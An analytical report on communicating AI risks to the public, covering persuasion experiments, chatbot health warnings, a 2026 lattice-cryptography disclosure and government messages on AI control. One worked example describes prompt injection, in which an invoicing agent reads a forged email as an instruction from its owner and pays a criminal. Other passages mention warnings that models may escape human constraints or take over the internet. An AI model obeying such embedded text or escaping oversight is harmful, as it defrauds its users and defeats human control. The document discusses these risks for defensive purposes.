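Half of each group read a version that credited a scientist, and half read one that credited a news article. The credited source clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. The gap between outlets in the Observatory's surveys may therefore have come from the content of the items, although The Economist and Fox News differ more in reputation than an unnamed scientist and an unnamed news article.

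Readers understood the texts without fully accepting them. When they were asked what the text said about AI's effect on the environment, their answers averaged above +70 for the positive version and below −70 for the negative one. Their own beliefs averaged about +29 and −21 respectively, compared with +9 in the comparison group. At most, their beliefs had moved little more than a third of the way towards what they had read. Brodeur and colleagues also found that every version made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, possibly because it alerted them to a subject they had not considered.

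### Informing and steering

Both energy texts drew on published research, so a communicator could use either one to move people in the direction she preferred without lying. A campaign that picks facts for their persuasive effect can do the same. It might be steering people towards a conclusion its organisers have already chosen rather than informing them.

No leaflet can hold everything, so its writers must choose which facts to include. Fischhoff's approach to risk communication is to choose the facts that would make a practical difference to someone's decision, whereas message testing is used to identify the facts that people find most compelling. These are often the same facts. A father deciding whether his daughter may use a companion chatbot needs to know that some teenagers have come to serious harm, which is also a compelling message. But he needs to know how common such harm is too,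 and a low figure might weaken the message.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain that vivid stories can make a harm seem more common than it is, but they still recommend using such stories to raise the importance of AI as a political issue, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that relies on this mistake is steering people, even if all its stories are true.

Their strategy also raises a question about motives, because they want governments to reduce catastrophic risks but propose talking about jobs, children and relationships. They answer that the same rules can serve both purposes. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help against more dangerous systems. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy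 grew into environmental policy. They admit that politicians could stop at age limits or symbolic bans, and say campaigners must deliberately connect each everyday harm to wider reform.

This answer is stronger on whether the strategy could work than on whether it is honest. Parents who support audits to protect their children get what they wanted if the audits do protect them. A bookkeeper who supports a campaign because of its message about jobs may not, since testing AI models for dangerous capabilities will not save her job. Campaigners could avoid misleading supporters by stating their main purpose alongside the message, for example: "We are most worried about losing control of AI, and we think these rules would also protect your children." If a message stops working once people know the campaign's main purpose, the campaign was relying on their not knowing it.

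Engagious planned to start with people's present concerns, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. This order is also designed to persuade, but the audience hears the claim about catastrophe and can reject it. A campaign that left out extinction because it polls badly would deny people that chance and fail to fulfil a duty to warn them.

Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that more information about extinction will alarm people, so they do not rely on the deficit model. Their work shows that giving up the model does not automatically make communication more respectful. Officials would not have served the Cumbrian farmers better by skipping the chemistry of caesium and testing which slogans the farmers liked best.

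### Warnings inside products

Popular chatbots carry a short warning such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings would help people who ask chatbots about their health. They randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups, one of which saw only the usual short warning.

The other four groups read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of an unsuitable answer from a chatbot. Two of these groups read about the risks of AI in general and two about risks specific to health. In each pair, one group also learned how language models work and how this leads to such problems. All participants then looked at the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects from diabetes to loneliness.

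People who read the cards trusted chatbots for health information less than people who saw only the usual line (an average of 2.73 versus 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 5). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect, so trust seems to have depended more on knowing where a chatbot might fail than on knowing why.

Zhou and colleagues also measured AI literacy, with two factual questions. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were the most confident that they could decide when to use one. The fuller warnings narrowed both gaps. The estimated fall in trust was 0.40 points for someone with the average score of 1.08 right answers, and each extra right answer made the fall about 0.31 points smaller. The estimated fall is therefore about 0.7 points for someone with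 no right answers and about 0.1 for someone with two.

A similar calculation suggests that confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot fell by about 0.6 points among people with no right answers and rose by about 0.3 among those with two. Only the more literate gained confidence. Lower confidence may be an improvement for people who had been overconfident.

This is the best support for the deficit model among these experiments. People who knew less had higher trust, and information brought their trust closer to that of people who knew more. However, a two-question test is a crude measure of literacy. The researchers also checked at least ten combinations of personal characteristics and outcomes, so chance could have produced the result for trust (p = 0.033). The result for confidence is stronger (p = 0.001).

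Lower trust in the experiment is not evidence of better judgement, because participants never had to tell a good answer from a bad one. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. One wrote that the chatbot's unreliability "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it". Zhou and colleagues suggest tying a warning to something the user can do immediately. A chatbot that answers a question about a medicine's dose could tell the user to compare the figure with the leaflet in the packet.

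Some warnings failed because they did not match people's experience. One participant thought the examples were much worse than the answers of any chatbot they had used, and another attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. Other participants learned something false. One concluded from an example about privacy that AI could retrieve a real patient's medical records.

The effect also depended on the task. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with an impairment. For emotional companionship, they made no clear difference, and people in every group preferred the chatbot. This may be because a warning about wrong answers matters little to someone who wants company.

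### Belief, policy support and action

A person can believe a warning without supporting a policy, and support a policy without doing anything about it. The experiments measured these outcomes unevenly:

| Source | Belief, concern or trust | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Higher estimates of extinction risk | More support for a pause | Higher stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause |
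| AI Impacts | Slightly higher estimates, but lower ones with counterarguments | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kestin and Soares | Higher estimates and more confidence | Slightly more agreement that the risk should be a global priority | Not measured |
| Johanna | Higher perceived risk | More support for regulation and a pause | Stronger intention to read and talk about the risks |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Higher ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Measured, but not among the article's main results | Petition signing measured, but not among the article's main results |
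| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Ranking of messages only |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Large changes in both directions | Changes in both directions, mostly smaller | Changes in some intentions to use or buy AI products |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lower trust in chatbots | Not measured | Changes in preferred tool for some health tasks |

Most of the entries under "Action" are intentions, and it is easy to say yes to a researcher. The Observatory's participants said how likely they were to vote in a hypothetical referendum. Someone who tells Johanna that they will read more about AI may forget within days.

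Trippenbach and colleagues have some evidence of what people do outside a survey. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several years of prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports linked chatbots to suicides. But a search takes a few seconds, and they acknowledge that search figures are volatile and may not predict lasting political activity.

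The experiments measured every change in the table in the same session as the message or, at Harvard, on the same evening. None of them shows whether the effect lasted a week. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of this kind of effect persisted. If that holds for its own first surveys, the 6.8-point rise in the estimated risk of extinction would shrink to about 3.4 points.

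Repeated warnings might have a larger effect than a single article. The Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name possible causes of human extinction. About 7% mentioned AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 24% in a later survey of 300 people, according to its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The first survey included Dutch participants, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Millions of people also started using ChatGPT in those years, and using it may have done more than any warning to make them think of AI.

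## What follows for AI developers

The companies that build advanced AI also sell it, teach people to use it and warn about its dangers. A company that sells a chatbot to hospitals gains when the public feels reassured. Some critics say it also gains from alarm, because a system that could endanger humanity must be powerful, and customers and investors pay for powerful systems. Listeners therefore have reason to discount both the company's reassurances and its warnings, and teaching them how language models work would not remove that reason.

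### The interested source

How far a listener should discount a company's statement depends on how readily the company would make it if it were false:

odds after the statement = odds before it × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a new diagnostic system is safe, and its maker announces that it is. If companies with safe systems make that announcement 95% of the time and companies with unsafe ones make it 80% of the time, the manager's estimate should rise only to 54%. If an outside laboratory passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, a pass from that laboratory should instead raise the estimate from 50% to 90%.

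A manager who barely reacts to a company's reassuring announcement about its AI system has not misunderstood anything, and a better advertisement would not help. The company could make its reassurance more informative by letting outsiders test the system and publish what they find, because a false reassurance would then be harder to keep up. Similarly, people learn little from a company's warning that its new model is dangerously capable if the company would have said so whatever its tests had shown.

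A claim can be true even if the person making it has an interest in it, and in the Politico poll about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere. But according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), surveys in Europe and the United States found that the public was more wary of AI than impressed by it, and trusted its makers even less.

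Ignorance is a poor explanation for this distrust, because most of the university AI experts in Pew's 2024 survey shared it. Explaining AI's benefits more often, as Eric Schmidt and Sam Altman suggest, is unlikely to help much if people distrust the executives doing the explaining.

### Starting from a decision

A company can avoid both promoting AI and frightening people by starting from a decision that people face. Morgan, Fischhoff, Bostrom and Atman describe a way to do this in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). A mental model is a person's working idea of how something happens, and it may be partly right.

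Their research on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why the method begins with interviews. Radon decays within days, so a house becomes safe once the owner stops more gas from building up, but some people believed that it contaminates a house permanently, as long-lived nuclear waste would. Someone who believed this would see no point in testing, and a leaflet on the dangers of radiation could have worried them more without making them any more likely to test.

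A developer could use the method for an AI agent that reads a small firm's email and pays its invoices. The decision might be whether a florist should let the agent pay without asking her first.

1. Map what experts know. Engineers, fraud investigators and bookkeepers draw a diagram of how money could go astray. A criminal emails a forged invoice with new bank details, the agent mistakes the text for an instruction from the owner, and it pays the wrong account. The diagram also marks where someone could prevent this, for example by limiting payments or requiring approval.
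2. Interview people. Researchers ask owners open questions such as "How do you think the agent decides what to pay?" and what they would want to know before switching it on. A quiz would find only the mistakes that its writers had already thought of. If one owner in ten holds a particular mistaken belief, 30 interviews have a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰).
3. Compare the two. Some owners may assume that the agent phones a supplier whose bank details change, as their old bookkeeper did. Others may know something the experts left out, such as that real suppliers often change banks in January. A questionnaire for a larger sample then shows how common each belief is.
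4. Draft the message. It covers only what could change the decision: "The agent can mistake text in an email for an instruction from you. In our tests it paid 6 of 200 forged invoices. When owners had to approve new bank details, it paid 1. Criminals may write better forgeries than we did."
5. Test and revise. New participants read the draft aloud, explain what they think it means, and choose settings for an imaginary firm. The researchers rewrite whatever people misread and test it again on others.

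The florist can combine the company's figures with her own. If she receives four forged invoices a year for £2,000 each, letting the agent pay without approval would cost her an average of 4 × 3% × £2,000 = £240 a year. Requiring approval for new bank details would reduce that to £40. She might decide that saving £200 is worth a few minutes of checking, or that she doesn't want the agent at all. Either way, the message has worked if she understood the risk.

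People running an awareness campaign would count the message as a success if it made the florist more worried about AI. Someone writing an explainer on the deficit model would describe how the agent learned to read invoices and expect her to trust it more. Neither approach would necessarily tell her which setting to change. In the experiment with health warnings for chatbots, too, explaining how language models work had no clear effect beyond that of describing where they fail.

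Hudson and Franklin cite a similar result for explanations of AI decisions. Numerical breakdowns of how much each factor contributed could overload ordinary users, while a simple written list of the factors improved both understanding and trust. Developers should judge an explanation by whether it improves understanding rather than trust, because a clear explanation of a bad decision ought to lower trust.

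### What people miss about AI risks

The first three steps take time, but developers can build on existing work. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one scenario, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes. The 24 scenarios, most of them based on reported incidents, illustrated 12 ways generative AI can fail. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked which failure each scenario showed, and the researchers reclassified two scenarios as a result.

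Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answer, such as false statements, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, when developers collected data badly or released a system too soon. Li and colleagues conclude that people can be good at using AI while knowing little about the harmful ways companies may develop it.

Much of what people miss therefore concerns the developers' own choices. Companies know the most about these choices but often have the least reason to publicise them, so outside researchers are most useful here. The participants came from an online panel and were probably more used to chatbots than most Americans, so the results could overstate the public's awareness of visible errors.

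Not every gap in knowledge calls for a message. The florist can set a payment limit without knowing where the training data came from, but an illustrator deciding whether to upload her portfolio needs to know whether the company will train on it. Li and colleagues also cite research on image generators in which people knew that the tools might put people out of work but overlooked risks to themselves, such as breaching someone's copyright. Another warning about jobs would not help a shopkeeper avoid breaching copyright when printing a generated picture on 500 mugs.

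### The lattice cryptography release

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, with results found by an internal version of its AI model Claude. The release shows that a developer can responsibly announce a discovery that sounds frightening and still leave the public confused.

Encryption protects data with a mathematical problem that an eavesdropper cannot solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved post-quantum standards to replace it. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points in such a grid is very hard, even for a quantum computer.

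One paper described a faster quantum attack on the kind of lattice these two standards use, and the other three supported the security of a simpler kind. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Some of those cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 members from universities and industry. CIRG published its own assessment on the day of the release.

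CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the advance lay in how the number of operations the attack needs grows. If n is the size of each building block in the lattice, a simplified formula for the new attack gives n^(log₂ n) operations, whereas an exponential attack might take 2ⁿ. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the first figure from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ and the second from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². But the simplified formula leaves out factors that are enormous in practice. The assessment estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need much less computation and are already far out of reach. Stronger versions of the standards also use more blocks while n stays at 256, so the improved growth rate does not apply directly to them.

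A much more alarming rumour had already spread. *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk had posted about hearing that an AI lab could break RSA-2048, a form of encryption used across the internet. The papers did not concern RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) led with the correction. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) had a more worrying headline but explained directly below it that the findings did not threaten current systems. *Anthropic discovers potential weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers* (The News International, 2026) likewise opened with "a potential way to break advanced encryption" and put the reassurance under the headline.

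All of these articles were accurate, but someone who read only the headlines could have come away either calm or worried. The campaign group Privacy International took a different approach in *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*. It began with the rumour that AI had cracked encryption and asked whether it was "as world-ending as it sounds". The mental-models interviews are based on the same idea of starting from what readers already believe.

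Two days after the release, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found...* (2026). A threat can be significant without being immediate, but most readers would have needed that explained.

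On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had each found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They added that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards.

| Who, and when | What they advised | How they put the uncertainty | Who could check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 November | It saw no real-world risk to today's security | It was somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics over the long run | Anyone could read the papers, and computers had checked the proofs |
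| CIRG, 30 November | Organisations should keep moving to post-quantum encryption, at the highest security level they can, and combine different kinds | The attack will probably improve, but nobody knows whether that will endanger real systems | Other cryptographers, using the published papers |
| Three US agencies and the NSA, 2 December | The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the move | "No immediate and widespread threat", but also "a significant threat" | Only people with access to the secret findings |
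| NIST, 3 December | Organisations should speed up the move, starting with critical systems | It remained confident in the new standards but wanted to review forecasts about security | Anyone, for the published papers |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Everyone should follow the NSA's steps | There was no immediate threat to the public | Only people with access to the secret findings |

Computers had checked Anthropic's proofs, but a bank cannot decide whether to replace its software just from knowing that a proof is correct. The panel did the most useful work by answering that question. It separated what it knew (the attack is far too slow to be practical today) from what it expected (improvements) and what it could not predict (whether they would matter). It also explained that waiting would be a mistake because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources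 than the new attack needs.

The panel had its own interests, since it recommended more investment in its members' field and depended on Anthropic for early access. But other cryptographers could check its reasoning against the papers as soon as both came out, which matters more than whether its members were completely impartial.

NIST (2026) had also approved the standards it was defending. Its statement gave organisations a clear instruction but was harder for the public to follow. It referred to "rapid advances in SI" without explaining in that sentence that SI is the US government's abbreviation for super intelligence. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that NIST named no affected algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries at all. In the absence of these details, technology executives and former officials posted their own views on social media.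 The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA was affected, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings.

Someone with a phone and a bank account could not tell from any of this what to do. Almost all the advice was for organisations that run computer systems, and most other people needed only to keep installing updates. Putting that in one sentence at the top of each statement would have answered worried customers' most likely question.

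### When a reassurance is true but incomplete

Anthropic's reassurance of 30 November was accurate about the lattice papers, but people had been asking whether AI could break the encryption they already used. Within two days, they learned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of it. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the early rumours included many unfounded claims, but the suspicion that companies were withholding such discoveries proved correct.

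The companies have not published the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what Anthropic knew when it released the papers. If it already knew about the other weaknesses, it had a strong reason not to describe them, because criminals and foreign governments could have used the details. Even from the name of an algorithm, an attacker can learn where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI also say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the choice was not entirely theirs.

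A company in that position could still have written that its papers did not cover all its research on encryption. This would have given attackers almost no help. It would have fed the rumours, but also kept readers from applying a statement about four papers to the whole internet. In Cumbria, the officials who promised that the sheep ban would last three weeks lost credibility for their later advice, even when it was correct.

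The two companies handled secrecy better in their joint statement. They acknowledged the weaknesses, said they were withholding their methods, and promised to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. That promise is more informative than another reassurance because keeping it costs money and outsiders can later check some of it.

The companies' commercial interest was unusually visible that month. According to a photograph caption in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026), Anthropic's executives were at the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November after the company's shares went on sale. News that its model had outdone human cryptographers could impress investors as well as warn engineers. That interest explains why a sceptical reader would want to hear from the panel, but it is not evidence that Anthropic timed the release for its shareholders.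 An early warning to people who run encryption is also valuable whoever profits from it.

### AI courses run by AI companies

Companies also speak to the public through the courses they run for schools and workers. The practical case for these courses is that a developer knows its product's faults before anyone else and can update a lesson the day the product changes. It can also afford to teach millions of people for free, and a school that turned down a free course might end up with none.

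The conflict of interest shows mainly in what the courses omit. Carmi and colleagues, for example, found no lessons on whether to use AI at all in the British government's free courses. In an interview described in Potarazu and Knoop's *Who gets to decide what AI literacy means?* (2026), Sam Illingworth defines critical AI literacy as "knowing when to use AI and when to leave it alone". Potarazu and Knoop compare AI to a medicine, which has a recommended dose and conditions in which nobody should take it. A drug company knows both, but it would rather advertise the recommended dose than the reasons not to take the drug.

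Their example of when not to use AI is learning. A student who lets a chatbot write an essay misses the practice, including the failed attempts, through which people learn to write. An AI company that judges its course by how much students use its product afterwards will find this lesson awkward to include.

Counting use can also hide whether a course has worked. Suppose a trainee has ten tasks, six of which suit AI and four of which do not:

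| | Suitable tasks given to AI (of 6) | Unsuitable tasks given to AI (of 4) | Total use | Right decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| After a course that promotes AI | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| After a course that teaches judgement | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Measured by total use, the course that teaches judgement appears to have had no effect, while the promotional course appears very successful. Even counting right decisions overstates the promotional course's success, because a trainee who gives AI every task gets all six suitable tasks right. A company should therefore report the results for unsuitable tasks separately. Research by Tully and colleagues suggests that being selective about which tasks to give AI is associated with knowledge.

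Schools can keep the benefits of a company's involvement and limit the conflict of interest by dividing the work. The company would supply money, access and a frank list of its product's known faults. Teachers with no stake in its sales would write the syllabus, choose the tests and use at least one competing product. The company could correct technical errors but could not remove the lesson on when not to use AI. If it refused to fund a course on those terms, the school would have reason to suspect that the course was partly meant to promote the product.

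### Practices with evidence behind them

Several practices follow for developers, though the evidence for them varies:

- Begin with what the audience has to decide, and test whether people can act on the message. In the study of health warnings, many readers knew that they should verify a chatbot's answer but rarely said how.
- Give outside experts enough time to examine a result, and let them publish their own assessment. The lattice release shows that this can produce clearer advice than a company or an agency gives alone. It may not persuade more people. In the experiment on AI and energy, crediting a text to a scientist instead of a news article made little difference to readers.
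- When safety requires secrecy, say that something is missing and why. The ground for this is the damage that overconfident reassurance did in Cumbria, and no experiment has yet tested it for AI companies.
- State a warning with the main objections to it. A company that leaves them out may raise more alarm, as AI Impacts' small polls suggest, but only by keeping its audience less informed.
- Let people's objections change the product. Residents of Logan resented Wing's decisions about its drone service, and no explanation of how drones fly would have brought back the local shops.
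- Never use trust, alarm or sales as the measure of whether people understood.

Many announcements do not need interviews, panels or consultations. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had found attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the full version of AES was unbroken, so Anthropic added that "no production software will have to change as a result". A software engineer who reads that sentence knows that they do not need to do anything. A developer can be just as brief when it discovers a fault in last week's update or stops storing customers' conversations. These announcements give people a fact they lack, and do not depend on any assumption about why anyone likes or distrusts AI.

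## What follows for governments

Governments have a wider conflict of interest than AI companies. The same ministers promote AI, regulate it and have to warn people about it, so a citizen who hears a minister call AI safe cannot tell whether the minister is speaking as a regulator or a promoter. But governments also have powers that companies lack, such as passing laws, paying compensation and creating rights of appeal. If a warehouse worker fears that her employer will use AI to dismiss her unfairly, a government can change what the employer may do, so it has less excuse than a company for just explaining to her how AI works.

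### Three official messages about losing control of AI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that two days later President Trump replied on social media that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) quotes another post in which he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities".

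In his posts, Trump assumes that people fear a robot invasion, and that they fear it because someone has deceived them. This is a version of the deficit model in which the public has false information rather than missing information, and it resembles Jensen Huang's complaint about people in the industry who spread fear. Trump asks people to stop worrying and trust him. But in polls that month, more Americans were concerned about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own, and a promise that robots will not invade does not address misuse. Trump also wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the danger being a hoax.

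In November, Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). This was a smaller change from the "hoax" posts than the quotations suggest. The day before those posts, Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) reported that he was not against some guardrails. At the end of September, he and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

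The November message is based on the assumption that people want to hear that someone is managing the risk. That assumption fits the polls better, since most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. To accept the message, people must also accept that competition with China will limit how much protection they get. Voters who believed the September posts, which called the risk a hoax, might still not see why guardrails are needed.

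Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called this "a dangerous tipping point" and asked other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt while Britain chairs it in 2027:

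- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham assumes that people have heard too little about the risks, but he makes developers responsible for correcting this and does not accuse the public of complacency. The fourth guardrail does make an attitude, confidence, a goal, but he ties it to how companies build AI and whether they keep it away from criminals, so the confidence would have to be earned. Ministers could test their own sincerity by asking whether they would be satisfied if the first three guardrails worked perfectly and most people still disliked AI.

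Burnham also told people where his view came from. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both have products to sell, and to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Because the letter is public, anyone can check whether the prime minister exaggerated it. His requests, however, go to other governments and to AI companies, so an alarmed reader has nothing to do except vote at the next election.

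The third message appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026) says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that the essay does not call for slower development, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

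The essay's warning about human survival takes up one sentence, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. The essay assumes very little about what ordinary people believe and presents them mainly as an audience that fake material can stir up. It recommends that states set red lines, share safety tools, help poorer countries obtain computing power and start by cooperating on uncontroversial matters such as disaster relief. It also criticises unnamed countries for their export controls, so its warning about a danger that no country can handle alone supports an argument China already makes against American policy. Readers should know this, though it does not make the warning insincere.

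Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网, published a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). It kept the warning about a threat to human survival but left out the remedies, though it linked to the full essay.

Of the three leaders, only Trump, in his September posts, blames the public's attitude on false beliefs. But in their messages all three treat the public as spectators, and none asks people what they think.

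### How US officials handled public comments on AI models

Governments sometimes consult the public about AI. In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, to seek public views on "open-weight" AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. If a developer publishes them, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model and alter it. This helps small companies and researchers, but it could make serious harm easier. NTIA invited comments in February 2024 and received 332 written replies.

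Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University studied what happened to them. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, found that the agency had asked about 52 questions and that most people answered only one or two. A follow-up study, Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 comments and compared them with the replies to similar consultations in Australia and Colombia:

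| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments received | 326 | 510 (447 published) | 73 |
| From individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| From companies and trade associations | 12% | 30% | 25% |
| From universities and research groups | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| From charities and civil society | 5% | 14% | 4% |

The American figure is roughly one comment for every million people. Most comments came from individuals, but those individuals were not a cross-section of the public. Most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the answer, for instance as computer scientists, engineers, artists or teachers, and very few wrote as consumers. A third of the individuals were anonymous, so officials could not tell what stake they had.

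The commenters seem to have differed from the wider public. Most supported open models, though they had some concerns. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, 23% supported publishing "powerful AI models" openly, 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The word "powerful" may have put some people off, but an official who relied on the comments alone could easily have misjudged public opinion.

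The commenters had no way to know whether their comments had changed anything. According to Aaronson, the agency did not respond to the comments, and its final report in July 2024 gave no details of them. The comments may still have influenced the officials who wrote the report. But a teacher who spends an evening on a government questionnaire and hears nothing back has a good reason to ignore the next one.

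More responses to a consultation would not solve the problem by themselves. Canada's government reported that more than 11,000 people took part in the consultation on its June 2026 AI strategy, which promises free AI training for everyone. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) reports that the participants were self-selected and that critics still complained that the strategy arrived "without any public debate".

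Das and colleagues tried to anticipate the public's reaction another way, by using a language model to simulate 3,200 Canadian adults, based on data from a survey of adult skills. The simulated adults rated 20 of the strategy's policies. Almost all the ratings of support (99.5%) fell in the upper half of the scale, but only 36% of the ratings for whether a policy would improve AI literacy did. The researchers do not present these as estimates of Canadian opinion. Officials could use such a simulation to look for weak points in a draft, but it is a poor substitute for asking people, because it can miss things they know that no one has written down, such as a Cumbrian farmer's knowledge that sheep refuse straw.

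### What people in Britain say they want

In late 2025 the polling company Opinium surveyed more than 2,000 British adults for Nesta, a charity that promotes innovation. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that only 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. While 29% wanted public bodies to adopt AI widely, 41% thought it was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. People were most comfortable with AI in the health service, but only 38% were comfortable with it there, compared with 28% for policing and defence.

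Respondents to the survey were also asked what should matter more in a public body's decision to use AI, and 46% chose public support while 18% chose saving money. Just over half (52%) wanted the government to consult the public before introducing AI into public services, and one in five would have left the decision to experts.

These answers concern who decides and for what purpose, but a minister who took the 40% as evidence that people lack knowledge would probably order a publicity campaign. People can distrust the public sector's use of AI because of what they know about the public sector. Many will remember the algorithm that marked down school-leavers' grades during the pandemic.

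The survey does not show that half of all adults would fill in a form with 52 questions, because it is easier to want a consultation than to take part in one. They may just want somebody like them to take part. A government could arrange that by choosing a few dozen people at random and paying them for their time, which would also avoid the bias towards people with a direct stake.

### When listening becomes a way to win acceptance

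Nesta ran workshops about Magic Notes, an AI tool that transcribes and summarises meetings for social workers. After discussing it, 74% of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Kathy Peach, who runs the Nesta centre behind the workshops, said the process "helps build confidence and trust" and that the government's plans for AI would fail without public support. An executive at the company that makes Magic Notes said the workshops had shown what "earns public confidence". Aaronson likewise argues that citizens who have no say may not accept AI.

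Critics of the deficit model may find this kind of consultation familiar, because it is used to win public acceptance, as leaflets once were. The organisers pick a tool they would like people to accept, invite them to discuss it, make some improvements and report how many approve. If people still object at the end, the exercise is judged less successful.

The 74% is also hard to interpret. Horton reports that at the start only 13% of participants were satisfied with how social care worked, but that doesn't measure what they thought of Magic Notes before the workshops. People who are unhappy with a service may welcome almost any change to it. However, the workshops also led Nesta to recommend rules on consent, a way for staff to report problems, and monitoring of waiting times and social workers' job satisfaction. Those measures could protect people whatever Nesta's motives were.

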